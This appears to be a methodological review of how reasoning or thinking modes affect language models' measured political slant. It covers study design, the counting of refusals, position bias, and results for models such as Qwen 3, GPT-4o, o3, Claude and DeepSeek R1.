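The cleanest comparison is between the same model with its thinking mode on and off, but switching modes may change more than the reasoning. *Navigating the digital spectrum* ran Qwen 3 in both modes with the recommended settings, which gave the modes different temperatures, length limits and values of top-p (a rule that excludes unlikely tokens before sampling). The study therefore describes its result as a difference between two complete set-ups. A tester can separate the effect of the mode from that of these settings by running both modes with the same settings, or each mode with both sets.

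Some models don't allow reasoning to be turned off. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how reasoning affects the way models interpret words such as "some" and "or", used two workarounds. Small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output always reason before answering, so the researchers supplied an empty reasoning section, and the models went straight to their answers. For closed models, the researchers compared the lowest available level of reasoning with the highest. That comparison can miss an effect that is already complete at the lowest level.

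Users can compare a reasoning model with its chat counterpart, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, to see which has the stronger political slant. But they can't conclude from this that reasoning causes the difference, because the two models were trained differently.

Prompted reasoning works with any chat model, but the added instruction might itself shift the answers, as rewording did on the Political Compass. To check for this, a tester can use several versions of the instruction and add a control instruction of similar length that doesn't ask for reasoning. The result may still not apply to models trained to reason with reinforcement learning.

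Testing several reasoning lengths can show whether the effect grows with the amount of reasoning, but the tester has to set the length. Sorting finished answers by how long the model thought gives much weaker evidence, as *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of whether models' values distort their numerical estimates, illustrates. In Claude Opus 4.7, longer reasoning went with less bias on eight of nine questions. But most models also reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on the side they disfavoured, so the starting answer partly determined the length. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that models reflect excessively when their reasoning conflicts with an initial guess. If a left-leaning model thinks longest about questions where the arguments go against its first answer, its longest reasoning texts will tend to end further right, even if the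 extra length has no effect.

### Holding the rest fixed

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) is a good template for comparing models with and without reasoning, although it studies cognitive biases, not politics. It tests seven models from four families: Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each run with thinking on and off. Thinking can't be turned off in DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3's thinking version, so Kraishan pairs each with a chat model from the same family.

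Kraishan fixed a set of 30 management scenarios before making any calls and gave the same set to every model. Each scenario has a control version and a version with one irrelevant feature added, such as an arbitrary number that might pull an estimate towards it. All prompts ended with the same instruction on how to state the answer, and the temperature was always 1.0. A political study should also keep the system prompt the same.

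Turning a reply into a score needs the same care. A program looking for a number from 1 to 7 might pick one up from the scenario if the model repeats it in its reply. Kraishan's program looked for the required answer format first and accepted only numbers that matched an option. It extracted a valid answer from 99.4 per cent of the usable replies. Kraishan also reserved space for the answer on top of the thinking limit, because long reasoning had cut answers off in a pilot. Without that space, the reasoning condition would lose the answers that followed the longest reasoning.

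When a model answers in free text, matching its reply to an answer option can introduce errors. *Navigating the digital spectrum* had each model classify its own reply, then compared that classification with any stance stated explicitly at the end of the reply. The two agreed in 95 per cent of clear cases overall, but in only 75.3 per cent for the smallest Gemma model. A tester should run this check separately for each reasoning condition, since a classifier that is accurate on short answers may be less accurate on long ones.

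A model may interpret the same question differently when it reasons. In everyday use, "some" usually implies "not all", but in logic it means "at least one". *Entertain, then Cancel* found that thinking weakened the everyday reading of "some", "or" or both in 30 of 40 open models. A model might therefore reject "Some welfare claimants are dishonest" as a slur when it answers at once, but accept it after reasoning because at least one claimant must be. This change would look like a move to the right. Testers can avoid such words or analyse the affected questions separately.

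### Recording how much reasoning took place

Kraishan requested ceilings of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens and logged how many tokens each call actually used. The averages were:

| Ceiling | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 thinking |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

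Only Claude's reasoning was zero at the lowest setting and grew with each higher one. For GPT-5.1, the service relaying the requests converted each token ceiling into an effort level, and all three positive ceilings produced the same amount of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 produced long reasoning even when the request was for none, and 79 per cent of R1's calls exceeded the 1,024-token ceiling. Reporting only the requested ceilings would therefore suggest that GPT-5.1 was tested with four amounts of reasoning, when it was tested with two.

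Effort labels are also unreliable across companies. *PowerBench* (2026), which measures how models treat requests that would shift power, ran eight models with reasoning off and at two effort levels. The median response used 84 reasoning tokens for GPT-5.6 Terra at "low" and 3,427 for DeepSeek V4 Pro at "high". GLM-5.2 had no level between minimal and "high". Results should therefore list the tokens used beside each label.

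### Repeating each question

Twenty-five scenarios had two versions and the five about anchoring had three, for a total of 65 prompts. Kraishan ran each prompt ten times with each of 19 combinations of model and ceiling, for 65 × 10 × 19 = 12,350 calls. The analysis leaves out the two combinations in which DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 exceeded a ceiling of zero.

Repeating a question makes its score more precise, but it doesn't add questions. Kraishan therefore calculated the difference between reasoning and no reasoning for each scenario, and treated the results as 30 observations rather than thousands. A political study should do the same. Asking ten questions about immigration a thousand times each would measure the model's answers to those ten very precisely, but would still provide only ten examples of how reasoning affects its answers on immigration.

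#### What the study found

Each scenario's bias score is

*s* = *k* × (average answer with the irrelevant feature − average answer without it) / (number of options − 1),

where *k* is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. If an arbitrary high number raises the average answer on a seven-point scale from 3.2 to 4.4, and people would also shift upwards, the score is 1.2 / 6 = +0.2.

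Reasoning did not make the models less susceptible to the biases. Ignoring the sign, the average score was 0.031 higher for reasoning models than for their counterparts (95 per cent interval −0.010 to +0.074), a difference that could easily be chance. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the size of the bias in any model. Of the six biases, only anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number, ran in the same direction as in humans in every model (+0.163 on average). The framing effect, in which people choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes are presented as gains or losses, was reliably reversed (−0.336).

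The score measures how far an irrelevant feature moves an answer, not political slant, so a model that leaned equally far left in both versions of a question would score zero. The findings are a reason to doubt that longer reasoning corrects biases in general, but they don't show which side a model favours or how strongly. The range of reasoning lengths was also limited, since Claude averaged at most about 800 tokens on any scenario.

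### When reasoning changes the preferred position

Reasoning can also change a model's position bias, which a tester might mistake for a political shift. Suppose a model otherwise scores zero on the social axis of the Political Compass Test. If reasoning makes it pick the last option, "strongly agree", on a random tenth of the propositions, its social score moves about 0.4 points in the libertarian direction without any change in its politics.

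*More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) tested for position bias on multiple-choice questions of knowledge and reasoning. In 12 of 13 set-ups, position bias was greater on questions that prompted longer reasoning, with correlations of 0.11 to 0.41 after adjusting for accuracy. Uncertainty about the answer could cause both the longer reasoning and the bias, so the researchers also interrupted the reasoning at different points and let the model continue. In one small model, the share of continuations that shifted towards the favoured position rose from 16 per cent at early points to 32 per cent at late ones. The full-sized DeepSeek-R1 had very little position bias overall (0.019 on the study's scale), but more in its longest reasoning texts (0.071).

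Knowledge questions have right answers that can outweigh a preference for a position. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked models to choose between investments with different returns and risks, where the choice depends on taste. They measured the effect of an option's position with and without prompted reasoning, with zero meaning no effect:

| Model | Immediate answer | Prompted reasoning |
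| :- | :- | :- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | 2.628 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 | 2.134 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 | 1.520 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.305 | −1.141 |

The effect grew in all four models, and in Qwen it also changed sign. A correction calculated from immediate answers would therefore make Qwen's reasoned answers worse.

Other studies are more favourable to reasoning, at least on factual tasks. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models' answers depend less on where the relevant document appears in a long prompt, though this is a different problem from the order of answer options. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that reasoning models acting as graders prefer later options, and that position matters less on factual questions than on questions of preference, which include most political questions.

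Testers should present the answer options in both orders, both with and without reasoning, and report the average and the gap between the two orders for each condition. If a reasoning model grades pairs of answers, testers should also swap the order within each pair.

### Deciding how refusals count

Reasoning may change how often a model refuses, so the answers with and without reasoning can cover different questions. In a hypothetical test of ten questions, each scored from −1 (left) to +1 (right), a model without reasoning scores −0.5 on six questions and refuses four. With reasoning, it scores −0.5 on the same six and answers the other four neutrally.

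| Treatment of the refusals | Average without reasoning | Average with reasoning | Apparent effect |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Leave them out | −0.5 | −0.3 | A move towards the centre |
| Score them as 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | None |
| Use only questions answered both times | −0.5 | −0.5 | None |

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) shows that the way refusals are counted can change the results substantially. Scripted users revealed their politics in 7,500 conversations with six models and then asked for the model's view. Timoneda measured how many points on a 0–10 scale the answers moved towards the user for each step in the user's position. On abortion, DeepSeek V4 Flash's answers moved 1.53 points per step when refusals were left out, but 0.36 when they counted as the midpoint. On climate change, counting refusals as the midpoint raised Gemma 4's figure from 0.20 to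 0.69, because the model mostly refused users who doubted the science.

The comparison also depends on what counts as a refusal. Timoneda counts replies that describe both sides without taking one as refusals, while other auditors might score them as neutral or even ideal. Using only questions answered both times can also shrink and skew the sample. When *Clash of Languages* kept only the cases that were complete across its comparisons, 704 of 2,464 remained. The missing cases are unlikely to be a random sample, since the models declined to argue against a proposal 2.86 times as often as they declined to argue for it.

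Having a grader score refusals doesn't solve the problem. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, studied replies to prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. In one set, Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. None of seven scoring tools detected this gap. The model graders that drew finer distinctions mostly rated a polite refusal as unbiased, so including refusals made the treatment of North Koreans look better.

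Refusals are also easy to miscount. In a second set of prompts, Kashif and colleagues' search for "I can't" at first missed 20 refusals because they contained a curly apostrophe. This made the refusal rate for North Koreans appear to be 1.15 times the rate for Americans, when it was 1.76 times. If a model words its refusals differently after reasoning, a similar mistake could create a false effect of reasoning or hide a real one.

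The safest course is to report the refusal rate for each condition and each political side, separately from the slant score. Kashif and colleagues recommend a third category for replies that open with a disclaimer and then answer. Testers can also calculate the most extreme results the refused questions could have produced. In the invented case, the average without reasoning could be anywhere from −0.7 to +0.1. In Timoneda's audit, GPT-5.5 refused only 7 per cent of the abortion questions, and its shift towards the user stays between 0.32 and 1.08 points per step whatever the missing answers might have been. DeepSeek refused 76 per cent, and its range is −2.04 to +2.76, so it could have shifted either towards the user or away.

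Offering a "prefer not to answer" option in both conditions makes refusals easier to count. In tests of social stereotypes, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that such an option rarely changed the measured bias by more than five percentage points. The option may have a larger effect on political questionnaires, because some GPT models seldom picked a side unless forced to.

### One set of answers, two headlines

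Even a well-controlled comparison can mislead if it reports a single number. In this invented example, a model answers four questions with and without reasoning, again on a scale from −1 to +1:

| Condition | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Direction | Extremity |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Without reasoning | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| With reasoning | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

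Suppose a model's left-leaning and right-leaning answers balance out without reasoning, and that with reasoning the right-leaning answers become neutral while the left-leaning ones stay the same. Researchers who measured only extremity could correctly report that reasoning halves the strength of the model's political answers, while those who measured only direction could correctly report that it gives the model a left-wing slant. Readers can see that only the right-leaning answers changed if the study publishes the change for each question, but not from either summary alone.

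Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) compared models' answers to matched pairs of cases and found that thinking removed the difference between the two answers in some pairs and created one in others. A political study can guard against this problem by counting how many answers moved left, moved right or stayed the same.

The two zeros in the example also need checking. If they are refusals that the tester scored as neutral, the model stopped giving its views on questions 3 and 4 rather than moderating them. Leaving those questions out of the reasoning condition gives a direction of −0.5 and an extremity of 0.5, so a third study could report a larger slant and no moderation.

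## What the comparisons with and without reasoning found

Published comparisons of political answers with and without reasoning differ in the kind of reasoning they use and in what they measure. The broadest covers ten chat models and measures how extreme and how spread out their answers are. A test of Qwen 3 measures the direction and spread of its answers. OpenAI has reported bias scores for its own models, and Anthropic has reported even-handedness for its own.

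### Prompted reasoning in ten chat models

In *Think Again!*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) gave ten chat models the Preference, Opinion, and Belief survey (POBs), which has 401 multiple-choice questions on 20 topics. Fourteen topics have two opposing positions, such as pro-choice and pro-life or socialism and capitalism. The other six cover global conflicts and personal tastes in areas such as sport, careers and famous people. The researchers work at IBM, and the ten models include IBM's own Granite models.

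The researchers asked each model every question five times in each of three conditions, at the model's default sampling settings. In the direct condition, the model gave only the letter of an option. In the reasoning condition, the researchers told it to write out its reasoning first. In the self-reflection condition, they showed the model its earlier reasoning and answer and asked it to reconsider.

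On a typical question, the options run from −1 (strongly on one side) through 0 (neutral) to +1 (strongly on the other) in steps of 0.5, and the model may also refuse. The study's non-neutrality index ignores the signs:

non-neutrality index = average of |answer value|, with each refusal counted as 0

The index measures how extreme a model's answers are. The researchers average the scores within each topic and then across the 20 topics. If a model answers four questions on a topic with "strongly agree", "disagree", "neutral" and a refusal, its index for that topic is (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.375.

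They also calculated a reliability score from the five repetitions. The score is 1 minus half the average difference between two of the model's answers, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 1.

| Model | Index: direct | Index: reasoning | Index: reflection | Reliability: direct | Reliability: reasoning | Reliability: reflection |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| DeepSeek 2.5 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
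| DeepSeek 3 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Granite 3 8B | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
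| Mistral Large | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

With prompted reasoning, the index rose in six models and fell in four, but five of these changes were 0.03 or less. Of the other five models, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 gave stronger answers after reasoning, while Granite 3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B gave milder ones. The range of scores also narrowed, from 0.36 to 0.79 without reasoning to 0.44 to 0.69 with it. Someone who tested only GPT-4o would have concluded that reasoning makes models more opinionated, the opposite of what testing only Llama 3.3 70B would have suggested.

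#### Fewer refusals can look like stronger opinions

Fewer refusals probably explain part of the rise in the GPT models' index. Both models refused often in the direct condition and much less often after reasoning, and the index counts a refusal as a neutral answer. If GPT-4o had refused 30 per cent of the questions at first and none after reasoning, while the average strength of its other answers stayed at 0.64, its index would have risen from 0.45 (0.7 × 0.64) to 0.64. That would match the reported change without any opinion becoming stronger.

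The 30 per cent figure is invented, but the study's breakdown by topic shows that GPT-4o could refuse often. Only 24 per cent of its answers on abortion were usable. Refusals can't explain the rise for Qwen 2.5, which gave usable answers at least 81 per cent of the time on every topic.

Newer models also refuse less when they reason. In *PowerBench*, averaged over eight models, the odds of a refusal fell to 0.31 times their value without reasoning at the first reasoning level and 0.21 times at the second. A model that refused half of the requests without reasoning would refuse about 24 per cent of them at the first level and 17 per cent at the second. The intervals around these estimates are wide, and the study does not establish whether the models' biases also change. But if refusals of political questions fall similarly, any index that scores refusals as neutral will tend to show models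 becoming more opinionated when they reason.

#### What the prompts demonstrated

The worked examples in the prompts may also have affected the results. Each prompt included two, and the first asked whether taxes on high incomes should increase. In the direct and reasoning conditions, the example answer was "Yes, slightly". The reasoning version added a short argument that weighed public services against investment and called a moderate increase reasonable. In the self-reflection version, the example answer changed to "Yes, significantly" because of economic disparities, so the model was shown an example in which reconsidering an answer moved it further left.

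Kour and colleagues intended the examples to come from unrelated domains, but taxing the rich is close to several of the survey's topics. The demonstration had no obvious effect on extremity, since self-reflection lowered the index slightly in eight of the ten models compared with reasoning alone. It could still have affected direction, which the index does not measure.

Some answers changed for reasons unrelated to politics. Llama 3.3 70B first answered that climate change would significantly affect its life. After reflection, it switched to the lowest option, explaining that a digital assistant has no physical presence. The survey counts this as a move from environmentalism towards industrialism.

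The index is also only partly about politics, since five of its 20 topics concern personal tastes. A model could therefore raise its score by using reasoning to choose a favourite sport. Kour and colleagues report that most models favoured progressive and collectivist positions. Newer versions leaned further that way than older versions of the same model in all three conditions, so reasoning did not remove this difference.

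#### Less agreement between repetitions

Reliability fell in nine of the ten models when they were prompted to reason. The average fell from 0.92 to 0.90, and to 0.88 after self-reflection. In the survey's units, the average difference between two answers to the same question grew from 0.15 to 0.20 with reasoning and 0.24 after self-reflection. If every difference were a single step, such as from "agree" to "strongly agree", the answers would differ in 31 per cent of pairs without reasoning, 40 per cent with it and 48 per cent after self-reflection.

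The researchers found no consistent increase in invalid answers or refusals. They suggest that a model may write different reasoning each time and so reach a different answer, or that reasoning may bring out conflicting considerations that make the answer less stable.

A model's political answers can become less stable without the model switching sides. *PoliticsBench* (2026), a role-play test with several stages, told models to write a "thinking" part before each response. With this step, some models moved past their initial neutrality, and models generally took firmer positions as the stages went on, but they rarely switched sides. The conversation also continued from stage to stage, so the thinking step may not have caused the firmer positions.

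### Thinking on and off in Qwen 3

*Navigating the digital spectrum* tested trained rather than prompted reasoning. The researchers gave four sizes of Qwen 3 the Political Compass Test in English, with the thinking mode on and off. In both modes, the model first answered each proposition in its own words. The researchers then made a short addition to the prompt, asking the model to pick the option that matched its answer.

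They used 300 sampled presentations of the test for each model in each of six conditions: with no role, as a centrist, and in a role from each of the four corners of the chart. Four sizes and six conditions make 24 matched pairs of results. For each pair, the researchers compared how far the scores varied across presentations:

| Measure of spread | Pairs in which it was smaller with thinking on | Median size relative to thinking off |
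| :- | :- | :- |
| Social score | 24 of 24 | 0.56 |
| Economic score | 16 of 24 | 0.85 |
| Area covered on the chart | 24 of 24 | 0.51 |

In a typical pair, the standard deviation of the social score was 44% lower with thinking on than with it off. The economic score also varied less, but the difference was much smaller and did not appear in every pair.

With thinking on, the average economic score was also 0.33 points further left, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.18 to 0.56. The average social score was 0.20 points more libertarian, but its interval includes zero, and the 8-billion-parameter model moved in the opposite direction.

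A third of a point is slightly less than the effect of changing one average economic answer from "agree" to "disagree", and less than the 0.5 to 0.8 points by which changing the test's language often shifts the score. Still, the larger Qwen 3 models already lean left, so the result does not support the idea that thinking pulls a model towards the centre. A tester who chose the thinking mode because its scores vary less would also be measuring a slightly different position.

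#### How far the result applies to the prior

In 20 of the 24 pairs, the prompt gave the model a political role. A smaller spread in those pairs may only mean that thinking helps the model stay in character. The average shift also combines very different roles, such as a Marxist and a supporter of laissez-faire economics. A leftward move makes the Marxist more extreme and the laissez-faire supporter more moderate, so the 0.33-point shift is weak evidence about the slant users see when they assign no role.

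The interval understates the uncertainty because the researchers calculated it by resampling only four model sizes. The two modes also differed in their sampling settings and token limits, so the shift may not come from the thinking alone.

A smaller comparison in the study includes immediate answers, in which the model picks an option without writing anything first. Written answers without thinking were 0.65 points further left and 0.72 points more libertarian than immediate ones, although both intervals include zero. With thinking on, answers were 1.91 points further left and 1.54 points more libertarian than immediate ones.

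Only 12 presentations per model matched exactly across the formats, so these figures are rough. If they are even approximately right, comparing a thinking model's score with an older score based on immediate choices would be misleading, because part of the difference would come from the change of format.

#### Two kinds of spread

Reasoning made answers less consistent in the IBM survey and more consistent in the Qwen 3 test. These results do not contradict each other, because the two studies varied different things. In the IBM survey, Kour and colleagues repeated the same prompt, so they measured uncertainty in the answers. The Qwen 3 test changed the prompt's presentation each time, so the spread in its answers also reflects sensitivity to that presentation.

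One model could show both effects, as these invented variances illustrate:

| Condition | Answer uncertainty | Prompt sensitivity | Total |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Without reasoning | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| With reasoning | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A tester would find that reasoning doubles the variance if they repeated one prompt, but cuts it by more than 40 per cent if they used many wordings.

The studies also used different baselines. The direct condition in the IBM survey allowed only a letter, while in the Qwen 3 test the model wrote an answer in its own words even with thinking off. Writing any text before choosing gives sampling more chances to lead to a different answer, which may explain some of the extra variation in the IBM survey. The Qwen 3 comparison would not show that effect because the model writes text in both modes.

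### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

On OpenAI's free-text test of political bias, the reasoning model o3 scored 0.138 and the chat model GPT-4o scored 0.107. Lower scores are better, so o3's result is 29 per cent worse. This difference alone is not enough to conclude that reasoning increases bias.

However, the two are separate models with different training, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reasoning. They could differ in their sample responses, the preferences used in post-training and the amount of work done on political answers. If o3's training on problems with definite solutions taught it to state firm conclusions, it would present more political opinions as its own, which the grader penalises. It might do so even when it reasoned very little.

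OpenAI also calls these two figures worst-case scores, so they may not represent the models' average answers. Because the scores have no sign, they can't show whether o3 leaned further left than GPT-4o or was more opinionated in both directions.

GPT-5 instant and GPT-5 thinking are more closely matched. OpenAI reports that the two showed about 30 per cent less bias than its earlier models, and that both did better on all five kinds of bias. If reasoning were a major cause of bias, the thinking version should have improved less, and nothing in OpenAI's summary suggests that it did. But there could be a moderate difference in either direction that a single rounded figure for both models doesn't show. GPT-5 thinking was also the grader, and it may have scored answers in its own style more leniently.

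Anthropic ran its paired-prompt test on its Claude models with extended thinking on and off, and "did not find that extended thinking on significantly improved the results". This comparison suits the question better than one between o3 and GPT-4o because the underlying model stays the same. But Anthropic reports the finding in one sentence among the test's caveats, without figures, so readers can't tell whether the scores stayed level, rose slightly or fell.

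Both Claude models scored 94 or 95 per cent with thinking off, so neither could improve by more than five or six points. At a score of 94 per cent, chance could produce a difference of about 1.8 points between two runs of 1,350 independent pairs. The result is therefore evidence against an improvement of several points, but a one-point gain could have gone unnoticed. Thinking might matter more for a model that starts with a lower score, such as Llama 4 Maverick, or for Claude without Anthropic's system prompt.

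A null result on this test is also little evidence that thinking leaves a model's political slant unchanged, because thinking could shift the model's own recommendations to the left or right without changing the quality of the essays it writes on request.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek's chat model, V3, and its reasoning model, R1, are an obvious pair to compare. V3 was used in training R1, although the two models' training differs. Several studies include both, but their results mostly concern Chinese censorship or role-play.

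*R1dacted* (2025) tested V3 on 10,030 prompts and found that it censored its answers at a significantly lower rate than R1. V3's censored answers included refusals, mostly about the Tiananmen Square massacre, and template-like replies that were positive about China and did not accurately answer the question. However, the researchers had selected the prompts because R1 censored them. Suppose two models each independently censor half of all sensitive prompts. On the prompts that the first model censors, its rate is 100 per cent and the second model's is 50 per cent, although neither censors more overall. A fair comparison of V3 and R1 would need prompts chosen without reference to either model's answers.

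*Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) also found more bias in R1, which had the highest composite bias score of six models. DeepSeek's chat model was second at about 0.262. The study links R1's result to selective censorship and nationalistic replies. Two other reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 (about 0.225) and a small Llama model trained on R1's output (about 0.246), scored lower than the chat model. If reasoning itself raised the score, those two should probably have scored higher.

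Where a model is hosted can also matter. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far R1's answers deviated from those of comparison models. On 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, R1 deviated significantly, but the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. Both versions are reasoning models, so reasoning alone can't explain the deviation. On 100 questions about disputed American issues, the two versions were nearly indistinguishable, and neither differed significantly from the other models. This doesn't establish that R1 is neutral on American politics, because the comparison models could share a slant.

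*Language, Culture, and Ideology* (2025) asked R1, V3 and other models to adopt several political viewpoints and judge from each whether political tweets were offensive. This tests how well a model imitates a viewpoint, which reveals little about its default slant.

### An analogy from social bias

Research on stereotypes has compared reasoning conditions in more detail than research on politics has. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* used two formats to test whether prompted reasoning changes how models treat gender, race and religion. In the separate format, the model judged one group at a time, such as whether a school should hire Mary as a mathematics teacher. In the side-by-side format, it had to choose between Mary and James. Neither format gave the model enough information to determine the right answer.

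The study's parity gap is the difference between how strongly a model favours one target and how strongly it favours the other. Zero means equal treatment, and 1 or −1 means that the model always favours the same target. The researchers presented the options in both orders and collected 25 answers to every prompt. These are some of the side-by-side results for gender:

| Model | Stereotyped sentences: immediate answer | Stereotyped sentences: prompted reasoning | Favourable scenarios: immediate answer | Favourable scenarios: prompted reasoning |
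| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.00 | 0.77 | −0.01 | 0.10 |

A positive gap means the answers followed the stereotype on stereotyped sentences, or favoured women in the favourable scenarios. Prompted reasoning usually strengthened whichever preference the task brought out, but it weakened Qwen 2.5's preference for women. When models judged each group separately, reasoning made little difference on most tests.

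Reasoning also made the results more consistent across 54 wordings of the prompt, especially in the side-by-side format. Qwen 3 similarly showed a smaller spread across presentations. In the social-bias study, this consistency meant that the models showed a stronger preference and rewording was less likely to reveal uncertainty about it.

If the same pattern holds for political questions, reasoning should matter more when a model has to choose between two candidates or policies than when it judges one proposition at a time, as on the Political Compass. But the pattern may not hold. A hiring question about Mary and James offers no relevant difference to reason about, so a model that must justify a choice has little to use except a stereotype. Two political candidates usually differ in policy, and reasoning about those differences could weaken a snap preference.

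The evidence on social bias is also mixed. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured bias through indirect associations and found that reasoning reduced it in some models but not in others, with results that also varied by stereotype. The sample included Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and testers can switch reasoning on or off in both. The effect of reasoning on one kind of bias in one model is therefore weak evidence of its effect on other biases or in other models.

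### An analogy from moral judgement

A model can keep its conclusion after reasoning but justify it differently. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested this with five models and 100 moral scenarios, ranging from runaway trolleys to ten contemporary dilemmas, such as predictive policing and encryption backdoors. Each model gave a two-way verdict, such as "permissible" or "impermissible", and named the ethical framework behind it from six options, including utilitarianism (judging by consequences) and deontology (judging by duties). Madur collected three answers per scenario with little or no thinking and three with light thinking, then compared the majority answers.

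| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdict changed | Stated framework changed |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

The stated framework changed more often than the verdict in every model, partly because an answer can move between six frameworks but only two verdicts. Some of the changes in the table would probably have occurred even if Madur had run the same setting twice. Within a single setting, the three verdicts disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, and the three frameworks disagreed on 4 to 22.

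The amount of reasoning does not explain the differences between models. Gemini used about six times as many reasoning tokens as GPT-5.5 but changed far fewer verdicts. Claude used only 33 reasoning tokens, a sentence or two, so the stability of its verdicts is weak evidence about how extended thinking would affect them.

Madur also found that thinking raised the average number of agreeing pairs of models from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 on the 21 scenarios where their first verdicts had differed. However, Madur had sorted the scenarios by the verdicts given without thinking. If some of those disagreements were accidental, agreement would rise in a second run whether or not the models reasoned. For the same reason, some of the 79 unanimous scenarios should produce a disagreement the second time, and four did. The increase in agreement would also lose statistical significance after correcting for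 the number of comparisons in the study.

On a political question, the equivalent would be a model that opposes rent control both with and without reasoning, but argues from housing supply in one case and from owners' rights in the other. A free-text audit could detect this change, but a questionnaire would not. A user who cares more about property rights than housing supply might find the argument from owners' rights more persuasive.

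### Results by direction, extremity, spread and even-handedness

The table covers the comparisons that measured political answers. No model in it has results for all four properties, so the table does not give a full description of how reasoning changes any one model.

| Property | Comparison | Result with reasoning | Main limits |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Direction | Qwen 3, thinking on and off | Economic score 0.33 points further left, no clear change in the social score | Mostly role-play; sampling settings differed |
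| Extremity | Ten chat models, prompted reasoning | Higher in six models, lower in four | Refusals count as neutral; a quarter of the index concerns personal tastes |
| Extremity, as a bias score without a sign | o3 and GPT-4o | 0.138 for o3, 0.107 for GPT-4o | Separately trained models; worst-case scores |
| Spread between repetitions | Ten chat models, prompted reasoning | Larger in nine models, slightly smaller in one | Small changes; includes non-political questions |
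| Spread between presentations | Qwen 3, thinking on and off | Median social spread 0.56 of its former size, economic spread 0.85 | Mostly role-play; sampling settings differed |
| Even-handedness | Claude models, extended thinking on and off | No significant improvement | No figures given; scores already near the maximum |

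## Where the slant comes from and what reasoning text does with it

Whether reasoning can correct a slant depends partly on how the slant got into the model. Researchers have proposed four explanations: the pretraining text, human feedback, training for truthfulness, and model size. The best-known studies of each date from 2023 to early 2025 and used models that are now old, but newer work has tested some of the same ideas.

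### Slant in the training text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, continued the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of news or Reddit posts from the left, the centre or the right. The partisan collections generally pulled the models towards their own side. Most of the shifts were small, but left-wing Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score on the Political Compass from 2.97 to −3.03. The experiment shows that partisan text can shift a model's political leaning, but it does not show whether ordinary training text leans left or right.

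Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured that lean directly. They sampled English documents from the published training data of three open model families and used two language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral:

| Text collection | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left documents per right document |
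| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
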